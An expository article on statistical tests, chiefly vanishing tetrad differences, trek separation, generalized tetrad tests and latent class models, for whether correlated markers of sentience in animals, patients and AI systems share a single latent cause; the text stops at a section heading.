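# Testing for a single latent cause with tetrad constraints and causal discovery algorithms

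## Correlated markers of sentience and the question of one cause or several

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences or, in a narrower sense, to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Nobody can measure it directly, so researchers who want to know whether an octopus, an unresponsive patient or an AI system is sentient rely on markers, which are observable traits or test results that they take as evidence of sentience. When several markers occur in the same systems, they may share one hidden cause, have several causes, or influence one another. Statisticians and computer scientists have devised tests to try to distinguish these possibilities using data on which systems show which traits. Psychologists applied the earliest of these to scores on mental tests, and the same mathematics applies to markers of sentience.

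For animals, a much-discussed marker is unlimited associative learning, roughly the ability to learn about new combinations of stimuli and to revise what was learned when circumstances change. Another is meta-memory, an animal's knowledge of whether it remembers something, which experimenters have looked for in rhesus monkeys. Markers for AI systems mostly concern internal organisation, because a system can imitate conscious behaviour without having any experience. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) includes representations of things as good or bad, and an internal model that represents how a system distributes its attention and helps to control it. How strongly a marker indicates consciousness depends on the population. For example, following commands may be strong evidence of consciousness in a brain-injured patient but weak evidence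 in an AI system (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024, *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*).

Researchers care whether markers occur together partly because they have little other evidence for judging the tests. There is no independent record of which systems are conscious, and Bayne and colleagues point out that nobody would need the tests if there were. Researchers can still check whether the tests agree. Two tests that both detect consciousness should give matching results, and because different tests tend to go wrong in different ways, a match is less likely to come from a shared error.

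Agreement among markers also affects how much evidence they provide together. If a single trait produces five markers, a system that shows four will probably show the fifth, so the fifth adds little. Anyone who combines markers therefore needs to estimate how they depend on one another. Koch (2026) makes this point about AI in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*. Current models take these dependencies largely from theory. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) derives them from a hierarchy of five levels for describing a system, and its illustrative assessments of current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assessor's assumptions. Tests on marker data would let researchers estimate at least some of these dependencies instead of assuming them.

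### The natural-kind strategy

The main argument for drawing conclusions about consciousness from clusters of markers treats consciousness as a natural kind, a grouping in nature that supports predictions from one case to the next, as gold and water do. *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* (Bayne and Shea, 2020) uses "consciousness" and "sentience" interchangeably and explains the strategy with the history of hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed the disease from signs such as jaundice and fever. Investigators then studied which signs and circumstances went together, and found two varieties. One spread in outbreaks, apparently by the faecal-oral route. The other had a longer incubation period and no obvious chain of transmission, and investigators later connected it with blood transfusions. The two varieties turned out to be caused by different viruses. Doctors still use the old symptoms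 as a rough guide, but they can now correct a diagnosis by testing for the virus.

*Methodological Encounters with the Phenomenal Kind* (Shea, 2012) shows that a new test can overrule the evidence researchers used to develop it without any inconsistency in the probabilities. Suppose that 95 of every 100 patients with jaundice and fever carry the virus, and that a blood test comes back negative for exactly the other five. The blood test is right about those five patients even though their symptoms suggest infection, and the symptoms are still a good sign of infection in general.

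Applied to consciousness, the strategy starts from agreed cases, chiefly adult humans who can report what they experience, act on it voluntarily and remember it later. Researchers then collect as many other properties that accompany these cases as they can, such as kinds of learning, patterns of brain activity and ways of performing a task. Next they look for what Shea calls a nomological cluster, a set of properties that occur together more often than expected by chance, given background theory, and in which observing some members supports inferences to the others. Finally, they look for the property that explains the cluster. Bayne and colleagues add that researchers should first validate tests in ordinary adults, then extend them to neighbouring populations such as infants and closely related animals, and revise their confidence in each test according to how well it agrees with the rest.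 AI systems come late in this order. A follow-up letter, *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024), places AI systems, lab-grown neural tissue and synthetic organisms made from animal cells further from the agreed cases than all other populations.

The strategy does not require a single hidden property. Bayne and Shea define a natural kind as any collection of natural properties that cluster better than chance "for a univocal reason". That reason may be a shared way of processing information, a process by which some features tend to bring about others, or descent from a common ancestor. Evidence against a single latent cause is therefore not automatically evidence against a natural kind in this broad sense.

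### Telling one cluster from two

Shea developed the strategy for the dispute over whether phenomenal consciousness and global availability are the same thing. An experience is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to have it. Information is globally available if it is ready for many uses at once, such as speech, planning and memory. The two go together in ordinary adults, so ordinary evidence cannot settle the dispute.

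Shea proposes running a wide battery of tests and looking for cases in which some markers appear without the others. Suppose that a local resonance in the cortex produces three markers: trace conditioning, in which a person learns to expect a puff of air shortly after a tone has stopped; susceptibility of the grasping hand to a size illusion; and the ability to detect new combinations of visual features. Suppose also that synchronised activity across distant brain regions makes information globally available and produces verbal report, meta-memory and a characteristic electrical rhythm. If the local process normally triggers the long-range one, all six markers come and go together in most people and look like one cluster. The rare person in whom only the local process runs shows only its three markers, which reveals that there are two clusters. If the markers never separate in this way across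 a wide and varied battery, Shea takes that as good evidence that consciousness and global availability always occur together.

Shea writes that deciding between one cluster and two "requires some sophisticated causal modelling". Shea refers readers to Judea Pearl's work on causality and warns that the models rest on assumptions, but does not set out a procedure. The tests for latent causes might provide one.

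### Taylor's objection

In *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, Taylor (2022) constructs a case in which researchers follow every step of the strategy and reach the wrong answer. The case depends on the possibilities that researchers may have left real markers of consciousness off their list and that "consciousness" may be like "jade", a single name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different chemical compositions.

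In delay conditioning, a puff of air arrives while a tone is still sounding, and people learn to blink whether or not they report expecting the puff. Most researchers conclude that this kind of learning needs no awareness and exclude it as a marker of sentience. But the psychologists Peter Lovibond and David Shanks have argued that the experimenters used a very strict criterion for counting someone as aware, so the exclusion may be a mistake.

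Suppose that all the accepted markers depend on one property, K1, which always comes with cognitive access, and that the wrongly excluded markers depend on another, K2, which is also a form of consciousness but can occur without access. Researchers trace the accepted markers to K1, conclude that K1 is consciousness, and extend their list by looking for further effects of K1. This search never leads them to K2, because K2's effects are not effects of K1. They therefore wrongly conclude that consciousness never occurs without access. Taylor adds that the same error would arise whatever the proportions, even with hundreds of correct markers and only two missing ones.

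Defenders can answer, as Shea does, that the strategy tolerates some mistakes, though widespread misidentification would defeat it. This reply works for scattered errors, but the error Taylor describes is systematic and removes every trace of one kind. A better reply is to include disputed markers from the start. Taylor objects that the longer list may contain markers unrelated to consciousness, leading researchers to mistake some other property for a second form of consciousness.

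The objection is fair, but a longer list is still safer for counting causes. An analysis of the short list cannot detect K2, whereas a sound causal analysis of the long list correctly finds two causes. The mistake with the long list comes afterwards, when someone decides what to call the causes, and the extra items don't make that decision any easier.

The choice of markers is still a weak point. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that different starting evidence could change the number of clusters researchers find. Bayne and Shea reply that a natural kind acts as "a sort of attractor", so groups with different starting lists should converge as they add markers, though they concede that this isn't guaranteed. Davoody Beni (2026), in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, argues more generally that inference to the best explanation, on which the strategy relies, is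 incompatible with the aim of staying neutral between theories.

### The statistical and causal terms

The tests start from a table with one row for each system and one column for each marker. The covariance of two markers, X and Y, measures how far they vary together:

cov(X, Y) = the average of (X − mean of X) × (Y − mean of Y)

The covariance between two markers is positive when systems that score above average on one tend to score above average on the other. Its size depends on the units of measurement, so researchers often divide it by the product of the two standard deviations to get the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1.

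A latent variable is one that nobody has measured but that supposedly influences variables that somebody has. Its loading on a marker is the strength of that influence. In the simplest model, each marker is the sum of a latent part and its own noise:

X₁ = λ₁L + e₁, X₂ = λ₂L + e₂, and so on,

where L is the latent variable, the λs are the loadings and the es are noise terms, independent of L and of one another. This is a one-factor model, because a single latent variable accounts for every correlation among the markers. If L and the markers all have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two markers equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 give correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. One latent variable thus fixes the whole pattern of correlations, and with enough markers that makes the model testable.

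A causal graph is a diagram with variables as points and direct causal influences as arrows. The graph of the one-factor model has an arrow from L to each marker and no others. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among systems with the same value of the third, knowing one of the two gives no information about the other. In the one-factor model, X₁ and X₂ are correlated across the whole population, but among systems with the same value of L only their separate noise terms vary, so the correlation disappears. In a causal chain from X₁ through Z to X₂, X₁ and X₂ are likewise conditionally independent given Z. Patterns of independence therefore rule out some graphs but can leave more than one.

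Inferring causes from independence requires assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the causal graph and none comes from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose one trait raises another directly by 0.3 and lowers it by 0.3 through an intermediate trait. The two are causally connected but uncorrelated. Regulation can produce such cancellations. For example, cold weather cools a house but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating, so indoor and outdoor temperatures can look unrelated.

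### Rival explanations of a cluster

At least five arrangements could make a set of markers correlate:

- One latent cause produces all the markers.
- Several latent causes each produce some of the markers, and the causes are themselves correlated, as when one brain process normally triggers another.
- The markers influence one another, as when a better memory helps an animal to learn, with no hidden variable behind them.
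- Many small causes each affect a few markers, and these sets overlap so much that every marker correlates with every other.
- Selection creates the correlation, for instance because researchers have studied mainly species that seem clever in every respect and species that seem simple in every respect.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch's facilitation hypothesis is a version of the single-cause explanation in which conscious perception makes a whole group of cognitive abilities easier to exercise. Some rival explanations can also pass tests designed to detect a single cause, so passing is weaker evidence for one than it might seem.

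The tests bear on how many causes there are and how they are arranged, not on whether any of them is sentience. Shea meets this problem even in humans. If the markers split into two clusters, the process behind one of them might be an early, unconscious stage that normally leads to consciousness, and Shea needs further arguments to decide the matter, partly about what the word "consciousness" refers to. The problem is harder for AI systems. The preprint *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* treats it as an open question whether any cluster of properties holds across humans, animals and machines, and proposes a latent-variable model to investigate it. Koch argues that even a pattern of indicators that stayed the same from brains to digital hardware would not show that the indicators track consciousness. A single latent variable behind the markers in AI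 systems could also be general capability, since Chandaria and colleagues find that the indicators of consciousness overlap closely with the features that general intelligence requires.

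## Vanishing tetrad differences: testing covariances for one common cause

The oldest test for a single latent cause comes from research on intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found strong correlations between school examination results in classics, French, English and mathematics. To explain them, he proposed that every intellectual activity draws on a general factor shared by all of them and a specific factor of its own (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable*, 2025).

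Other causal structures can produce positive correlations too, but a single general factor also implies exact equations between the correlations. Researchers can check these equations without measuring the factor.

### The three tetrad equations

Take four markers that follow the linear one-factor model, X₁ = λ₁L + e₁ and so on. To keep the algebra short, let every variable have a mean of zero. The covariance of markers 1 and 2 is then the average of their product, which multiplies out to

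λ₁λ₂L² + λ₁Le₂ + λ₂Le₁ + e₁e₂

The noise terms are independent of L and of one another, so the last three parts average to zero. The average of L² is the variance of L, written φ. This leaves

cov(1,2) = λ₁λ₂φ

and the same reasoning gives λ₁λ₃φ for markers 1 and 3, and so on. There are three ways to split four markers into two pairs. Multiplying the covariances of the two pairs gives the same result each time:

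cov(1,2)cov(3,4) = λ₁λ₂ φ × λ₃λ₄ φ = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄φ²

cov(1,3)cov(2,4) = λ₁λ₃ φ × λ₂λ₄ φ = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄φ²

cov(1,4)cov(2,3) = λ₁λ₄ φ × λ₂λ₃ φ = λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄φ²

A tetrad difference is the difference between two of these products, and it vanishes when it equals zero. A single latent cause makes all three tetrad differences vanish, whatever the loadings are. This result assumes linear effects and uncorrelated noise terms, but it does not require normally distributed markers. If two of the differences vanish, the third must too, so only two are independent.

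### Worked examples

Suppose L and the markers all have a standard deviation of 1, so that covariances are correlations. The loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The table gives the six correlations and the three products for each of three arrangements. In the first, all four markers depend on one factor. The other two arrangements each have two factors correlated at 0.5, and the correlation between markers of different factors is 0.5 times the product of their loadings.

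| | One factor | Markers 1, 2 on one factor; 3, 4 on another | Markers 1, 2, 3 on one factor; 4 on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁₂ | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| r₁₃ | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| r₁₄ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| r₂₃ | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| r₂₄ | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| r₃₄ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| r₁₂ × r₃₄ | 0.168 | 0.168 | 0.084 |
| r₁₃ × r₂₄ | 0.168 | 0.042 | 0.084 |
| r₁₄ × r₂₃ | 0.168 | 0.042 | 0.084 |

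With one factor, all three products equal 0.168. With two markers on each factor, the products are 0.168, 0.042 and 0.042, so only one tetrad difference vanishes. The largest product pairs marker 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, which shows how the markers group. It exceeds each of the others by λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the factors. Here that difference is 0.126.

*Latent Variables, Causal Models and Overidentifying Constraints* (Glymour and Spirtes, 1988) reports this pattern in the scores of 799 schoolgirls who took the Scholastic Aptitude Test in the 5th, 7th, 9th and 11th grades. The covariance of the 5th and 7th grade scores times the covariance of the 9th and 11th grade scores is about 15,530. The other two pairings give products of about 12,990 and 13,090. If the true difference between these last two products were zero, a gap as large as the one observed would arise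 by chance about 76% of the time. For the gap between each of them and the first product, that probability is zero to four decimal places.

A single fixed "test-taking ability" therefore cannot explain the scores, at least in a linear model. An ability that changes gradually from one test to the next implies the observed pattern. So does a model with only two latent variables, an earlier and a later one, which Glymour and Spirtes consider less plausible. The tetrads do not distinguish between these two models. Markers measured at different ages could fail the tetrad test in the same way even if one slowly changing trait caused them all.

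### Why four markers are too few

The last column of the table has two factors, yet all three tetrad differences vanish. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables*, point out that this happens whenever three markers reflect one latent variable and the fourth reflects another, no matter how the two latent variables are related. The fourth marker behaves like a weak marker of the first factor, with an apparent loading of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and everything else that affects it looks like noise.

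No other test on the same four markers could distinguish these cases. Among systems with the same value of the first factor, the fourth marker is independent of the other three, so the condition that defines a single common cause holds exactly.

Adding another marker of the second factor solves this problem, because researchers can then form a set of four with two markers from each factor, and two of its tetrad differences will not vanish. Shea's imaginary case has two brain processes with three markers each, and six markers form 15 sets of four. Nine of these sets contain two markers of each process and would reveal the second cause. The other six contain three markers of one process and one of the other, and would look as if they had a single cause. Researchers who studied only one of those six sets would wrongly infer a single cause, however much data they had. Algorithms that sort markers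 into clusters therefore compare many overlapping sets, and Silva and colleagues' algorithm requires at least three pure markers of each latent variable.

### Tetrads as rank constraints

A tetrad difference is also the determinant of a two-by-two block of the covariance matrix. In the one-factor example, the block with markers 1 and 2 as rows and markers 3 and 4 as columns is

| | Marker 3 | Marker 4 |
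|---|---|---|
| Marker 1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Marker 2 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Each number in the top row is 8/7 of the number below it. The rows are proportional, so the block has only one independent row (rank 1) and its determinant is zero. With two factors, the block with markers 1 and 3 as rows and markers 2 and 4 as columns has rows (0.56, 0.20) and (0.21, 0.30). These rows are not proportional, so the block has rank 2.

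This formulation extends to larger blocks and to more than one latent variable. Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma (2010), in *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models*, proved a theorem that gives the rank of any block from the causal graph. The theorem relies on treks between pairs of variables, where a trek starts at a common source and follows the arrows down to each variable. One side of the trek may have no arrows, as when one variable causes the other. In a linear model, the covariance of two variables is a sum over the treks between them, and each trek contributes the product of the coefficients along its arrows and the variance of the noise at its source.

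By the theorem, the rank of the block of covariances between two groups of variables, A and B, is at most the smallest number of variables needed to block every trek between them. A variable may block a trek on the side that leads to A or on the side that leads to B, and one that has to block on both sides counts twice. The rank equals this smallest number unless the coefficients take special values that lower it, the same kind of coincidence that the faithfulness assumption excludes. In the one-factor model, L blocks every trek between any two pairs of markers, so every such block has rank 1 and every tetrad difference vanishes.

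A tetrad difference vanishes for all values of the coefficients exactly when a single variable, called a choke point, blocks all the relevant treks on the same side. Glymour and Spirtes conjectured a condition of this kind in 1988, and Spirtes, Glymour and Richard Scheines published the tetrad representation theorem in 1993. Shafer, Kogan and Spirtes later simplified the proof in *A Generalization of the Tetrad Representation Theorem*.

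The choke point can also be an observed marker. If marker 1 is the cause of the other three, it blocks all the treks and all three tetrad differences vanish. Selective sampling of systems can produce the same equations. Researchers can detect a marker that is the common cause with partial correlations, which measure the correlation left between two variables after removing the linear effect of a third. If marker 1 causes the others, the partial correlation of markers 2 and 3 given marker 1 is zero. In the one-factor example, by contrast, the partial correlation of markers 1 and 2 given marker 3 is about 0.45.

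Glymour and Spirtes rely on a general fact about causal graphs without loops that contain only the four measured variables and their noise. If such a graph implies a vanishing tetrad difference, it also implies that some partial correlations vanish. So if a tetrad difference vanishes in the data but no partial correlation does, a good explanation needs a latent variable. The documentation for the R function *vanishing.tetrads* (Shipley, 2023) states the condition on partial correlations in terms of dependence, requiring every pair of the four variables to remain dependent given every possible set of the others.

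Larger blocks can reveal more latent variables. In an example from *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023), two latent variables separate three observed variables from three others, and the three-by-three block of covariances between the two groups has rank 2. A two-by-two block could not show this, because its rank cannot exceed 2 however many latent variables there are.

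Drton, Massam and Olkin (2008), in *Moments of Minors of Wishart Matrices*, apply the idea to body measurements of 305 fifteen-year-old girls. They put height, arm span and forearm length in one group, and weight, chest girth and chest width in the other. If two latent variables account for all the correlations between the groups, the three-by-three block of those correlations should have a determinant of zero. The test gave a p-value of 0.42, so the data were consistent with this hypothesis. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true. When they swapped forearm length with chest width, the p-value fell to 0.0034, so two latent variables did not fit the correlations between the new groups.

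However, the rank is not always the number of latent causes. Sullivant and colleagues give a spider-shaped graph in which a single variable separates groups A and B, but the covariance block between them can have rank 2. The variable counts twice because it has to block some treks on the side leading to A and others on the side leading to B. *Nested Covariance Determinants and Restricted Trek Separation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (2018) also gives examples of covariance constraints that trek separation does not explain.

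### Testing one tetrad difference

Even if a tetrad difference is exactly zero in the population, it will rarely be zero in a sample, so researchers need to know how much it varies by chance. Wishart (1928), in *Sampling errors in the theory of two factors*, worked this out for normally distributed variables. Drton and colleagues derive the result again as a special case of a formula for larger determinants. Rescaled for sample covariances, the variance of the estimate of τ = cov(1,3)cov(2,4) − cov(1,4)cov(2,3) is

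(n − 1)/n³ × [(n + 2) D₁₂ D₃₄ − n D₁₂₃₄ + 3n τ²]

Here n is the number of systems minus one. D₁₂ is the determinant of the covariance matrix of markers 1 and 2, which is var(1)var(2) − cov(1,2)². D₃₄ is the same quantity for markers 3 and 4, and D₁₂₃₄ is the determinant for all four. Under the hypothesis that τ is zero, the last term drops out. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

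To run the test, researchers put the sample values into the formula, divide the sample tetrad difference by its standard error, and compare the result with a standard normal distribution. They reject the hypothesis at the 5% level if the ratio is beyond about ±1.96. Drton and colleagues show that the ratio is the same whether it is calculated from covariances or correlations.

The formula also indicates how many systems a study needs. In the example with two markers on each factor, the difference of 0.126 has a standard error of about 0.042 in a sample of 201 systems, so the expected result is three standard errors from zero. With 51 systems the standard error is about 0.087, and the test would usually miss the second factor. The required sample grows steeply as the correlation between the factors rises. If they correlate at 0.95 instead of 0.5, the difference shrinks to 0.016, and a study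 needs nearly 10,000 systems for the expected result to be three standard errors from zero. This matters for Shea's two brain processes, because two causes that almost always occur together are the hardest to distinguish from a single cause.

Shipley warns that the test, which relies on a normal approximation, is biased in small samples. The approximation also fails when all four covariances in a tetrad difference are zero, because small changes in any one of them then have no first-order effect on the difference. Drton and Xiao (2016), in *Wald tests of singular hypotheses*, studied how Wald statistics behave in large samples in such cases. Markers that are nearly uncorrelated across groups come close to this case, and their tetrad differences are nearly zero because their covariances are small, whether or not the markers share a common cause.

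### Testing many tetrads together

Each set of four markers has three tetrad differences, so p markers have p(p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3)/8. Only p(p − 3)/2 of the constraints are independent, because a one-factor model expresses the p(p − 1)/2 covariances in terms of p loadings.

| Markers | Sets of four | Tetrad differences | Independent under one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
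| 6 | 15 | 45 | 9 |
| 10 | 210 | 630 | 35 |
| 20 | 4,845 | 14,535 | 170 |

Testing each difference separately at the 5% level would produce many false alarms. In 1990 the sociologist Kenneth Bollen introduced a test of many tetrad differences at once that also works for data that are not normally distributed. Its statistic is

T = n tᵀ V⁻¹ t

where n is now the sample size, t is the list of sample tetrad differences and V is an estimate of how they vary and covary from sample to sample, scaled for sample size. Bollen estimates V from fourth moments, which are averages of products of four deviations from the mean, and so does not have to assume a normal distribution. If all the tetrad differences are zero in the population, T follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as there are independent differences in the list.

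Redundant tetrad differences must be removed first, because otherwise V has no inverse. The results can vary somewhat depending on which ones are kept. *Model Evaluation in Generalized Structured Component Analysis Using Confirmatory Tetrad Analysis* (Ryoo and Hwang, 2017) describes the usual remedy, which is to repeat the test with several random selections.

Bollen and Kwok-fai Ting built a method called confirmatory tetrad analysis on this statistic. A researcher writes down a causal model, lists the tetrad differences that should vanish if the model is correct, removes the redundant ones and tests the rest together. The method can also compare two models if all the tetrad differences that vanish under one also vanish under the other. The difference between their T statistics then tests the extra constraints of the stricter model.

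Gamst-Klaussen, Gudex and Olsen (2018), in *Exploring the causal and effect nature of EQ-5D dimensions*, applied the method to a health questionnaire answered by 7,933 people in six countries. The questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In a one-factor model, a latent quality of life affects all five answers, but pain might instead cause poor quality of life. The researchers compared the one-factor model with two others, in which some items cause the latent variable and the rest are its effects.

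The one-factor model implies that all 15 tetrad differences vanish, but the data strongly contradicted this, with a chi-square of 1,500. Treating pain and anxiety as causes of the factor rather than effects reduced the chi-square to 894, and treating mobility as a cause too reduced it to 106. Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues prefer this last model, in which only self-care and usual activities are effects. They report 15 degrees of freedom for the one-factor model, although only five of its constraints are independent. The chi-square is so large that the model would be rejected with either count.

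Even the preferred model failed the test (p < 0.0001). Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues note that this is usual in large samples, where the test detects deviations too small to matter. Ryoo and Hwang's two-factor and four-factor models of social-skills ratings for 18,174 children also failed. They consider the test impractical for a single model above about 1,000 cases, so they compare models instead.

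Markers of sentience could also be a mixture of causes and effects. For example, an internal model of attention might help to produce consciousness instead of resulting from it. A set of four markers with two causes and two effects has one vanishing tetrad difference, so the test can detect the mixture. A set with one cause and three effects has three, the same number as a set of four effects, so the test can't tell them apart. The same problem arises with three markers of one latent variable and one of another, and in both cases only a longer list of markers helps.

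### How nonlinear effects mislead the test

Everything so far assumes that the latent variable has linear effects. Ying and colleagues show that without this assumption, the test can wrongly reject or wrongly accept a single common cause.

Their first counterexample has a single latent cause and still fails the test. Suppose that markers 1 and 2 depend on both L and L², while markers 3 and 4 depend on L alone, and that L and the noise terms follow standard normal distributions. L and L² are then uncorrelated, so the curved effects add to the covariance of markers 1 and 2 and to no other covariance. Take effects of L of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1 on the four markers, and effects of L² of 0.3 and 0.4 on markers 1 and 2. The covariance of markers 1 and 2 is

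0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.49

where the 2 is the variance of L². The covariance of markers 3 and 4 is 1.5, so the product for this pairing is 0.735. The other two products are both 0.375. One tetrad difference vanishes and two do not, exactly as if markers 1 and 2 had a second cause of their own. In the linear analysis L² acts as that second cause.

In the second counterexample, the markers pass the test even though they are not independent given the latent variable L. Marker 2 depends on L and on the product of L and marker 1, so marker 1 influences marker 2 directly, with a strength that varies with L. The linear part of the product only changes the apparent loading of marker 2. Because the distributions are symmetric, the rest of the product has zero covariance with every other marker. All three tetrad differences therefore vanish for every value of the coefficients, and covariances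 cannot reveal the direct influence, however large the sample.

Both problems are plausible for markers of sentience. A test score may level off once a system reaches the top of the scale, and one ability may be useful only to systems that already have another. Markers that researchers record only as present or absent raise another problem, since the probability that a marker is present cannot follow a straight line beyond 0 or 1.

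### The generalized tetrad test

Ying and colleagues propose a test that allows for curved effects. It replaces covariances with what they call confounding bridge functions. A bridge function h transforms marker 4 so that, on average, L affects h(X₄) in exactly the way it affects marker 2. Nobody can observe L, but marker 3 can stand in for it. Under the test's assumptions, there is only one function h for which

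the average of X₂ given X₃ = the average of h(X₄) given X₃

and researchers can estimate it from the data. They estimate a second function, g, which transforms marker 3 to match marker 2, with marker 4 standing in for L. The test then brings in marker 1, which had no part in either estimate. If all four markers are independent given L, then for every value of X₁

the average of X₂ = the average of h(X₄) = the average of g(X₃)

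In a linear model this reduces to the old test. The function h is a straight line with slope cov(2,3)/cov(3,4). If h(X₄) and marker 2 have the same covariance with marker 1, then cov(1,2) equals this slope times cov(1,4). Multiplying both sides by cov(3,4) gives cov(1,2)cov(3,4) = cov(1,4)cov(2,3), which is one of the tetrad equations.

When the effects are nonlinear, h can also be nonlinear. In the first counterexample, the bridge functions are quadratic and the generalized equations hold, so the test correctly accepts a single cause. In the second, the equations fail for almost all coefficient values, so the test can detect the direct influence.

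The method assumes that suitable bridge functions exist and that markers 3 and 4 carry enough information about each other to make those functions unique. If both markers are categorical, they need the same number of categories. Passing the test does not prove that there is a single cause, since other arrangements can also satisfy the generalized equations.

Ying and colleagues compared the tests on 1,000 simulated data sets for each setting and sample size. They ran the generalized test once with linear bridge functions and once with flexible curves. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each test rejected a single common cause at the 5% level, first with 500 systems and then with 1,000.

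| True arrangement | Classical test | Generalized, straight lines | Generalized, flexible curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause, linear effects | 4.4 / 4.6 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.4 |
| One cause, slightly curved effects | 8.5 / 15.5 | 1.8 / 6.3 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| One cause, more strongly curved effects | 85.2 / 99.5 | 75.8 / 99.4 | 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Marker 1 also affects marker 2 by 0.15 | 73.4 / 97.6 | 54.6 / 90.6 | 44.8 / 86.5 |
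| Marker 1 also affects marker 2 by 0.3 | 100 / 100 | 99.9 / 100 | 97.4 / 100 |

The third row uses the same coefficients as the numerical example above. With 1,000 systems, the classical test wrongly rejected a single cause almost every time, and it did worse with more data because a larger sample makes the effect of the curvature easier to detect. The flexible test almost never made this mistake, but it was less sensitive. With 500 systems, it detected the weaker direct effect in 45% of data sets, against 73% for the classical test. It is also more conservative than necessary, rejecting a true hypothesis less than 1% of the time when 5% would be acceptable. Both settings with a direct effect used a linear model, so these simulations do not show how often the test would detect the kind of influence in the second counterexample.

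Ying and colleagues also applied the tests to two real data sets. In the first, 301 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils took four tests of spatial ability: visual perception, cubes, paper form board and lozenges. After adjustment for gender, age, grade and school, the classical test gave a p-value of 0.255, and three versions of the generalized test gave 0.417, 0.504 and 0.477. In the second, from the World Values Survey, 3,997 people in Canada rated how justifiable they found claiming government benefits without entitlement, avoiding a fare, cheating on taxes and accepting a bribe. After adjustment for gender, age, education and income, the p-values were 0.787 for the classical test and 0.235, 0.281 and 0.275 for the generalized versions. The generalized test did not reject a single common cause in either data set, whichever roles the four variables were assigned.

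Ying and colleagues interpret the latent variables as spatial ability and honesty. The spatial result is statistically less secure because it comes from only 301 pupils, and in simulation the flexible test missed more than half of the weaker direct effects even with 500 systems. The survey is large enough to make a non-rejection more informative, but the test cannot show that the latent variable is honesty. A general reluctance to admit to tolerating bad behaviour would also make the four answers correlate and could pass the same test. Because each analysis used only four variables, both results are also compatible with a second latent variable behind one of the four.

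## Local independence tests, and their use on consciousness scales for brain-injured patients

Researchers record many markers only as present or absent, such as whether a brain-injured patient's eyes follow a moving mirror. The standard derivation of the tetrad equations assumes linear effects, so it does not apply directly to these markers. Local independence, the condition that markers are unrelated among systems with the same value of the latent variable, does not require linear effects. Researchers can test it on markers of any type if they make restrictive assumptions about the latent variable.

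### Two hidden classes

The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld developed the simplest model for yes/no markers, the latent class model, around 1950. It divides the systems into a few hidden classes. Within a class, each marker appears with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

Suppose that half of 1,000 systems have some latent property, and that each marker appears in 80% of the systems with the property and 20% of the rest. For two markers, the expected numbers are:

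| | With the property | Without it | All systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both markers | 320 | 20 | 340 |
| Only marker 1 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Only marker 2 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Neither | 20 | 320 | 340 |

The covariance of two yes/no markers is the proportion of systems with both, minus the product of the two separate proportions. Each marker appears in half of all systems and 34% show both, so the covariance is 0.34 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09. Among the 500 systems with the property, 64% show both markers, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.8, so the covariance is zero. It is also zero among the other 500, where 4% show both. The whole correlation comes from mixing the two classes. In general,

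cov(1,2) = π(1 − π)(p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂)

where π is the share of systems with the property, and p and q are a marker's probabilities with and without it.

Researchers cannot observe the classes, so they have to test the model on the last column alone. Three markers are too few for this. They can occur in eight patterns, whose proportions add up to 1, so seven proportions are free to vary. The two-class model also has seven unknowns, namely the size of one class and two probabilities for each marker. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence for the model. Some data would still rule it out, such as one negative correlation alongside two positive ones, but three positively correlated markers will often fit perfectly, whatever produced them.

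Four markers have 15 free proportions and the model has nine unknowns, which leaves six constraints to test. Two of these are the tetrad equations. The other four concern how often three or four markers occur together, which covariances do not measure. With six markers there are 50 constraints. To run the test, researchers estimate the unknowns, calculate how many systems should show each pattern, and compare these counts with the observed counts in a chi-square test.

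In the example, 20.6% of systems should have all four markers, and another 20.6% should have none. Each combination of exactly three markers should occur in 5.4% of systems, and each combination of exactly two in 2.6%. If the markers were unrelated, every pattern would occur in 6.25% of systems. A model that fits also gives the probability that each system belongs to a given class. A system with all four markers has a 99.6% probability of having the property, one with three markers has a 94% probability, and one with two has a 50% probability.

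### Why an unrestricted common cause is untestable

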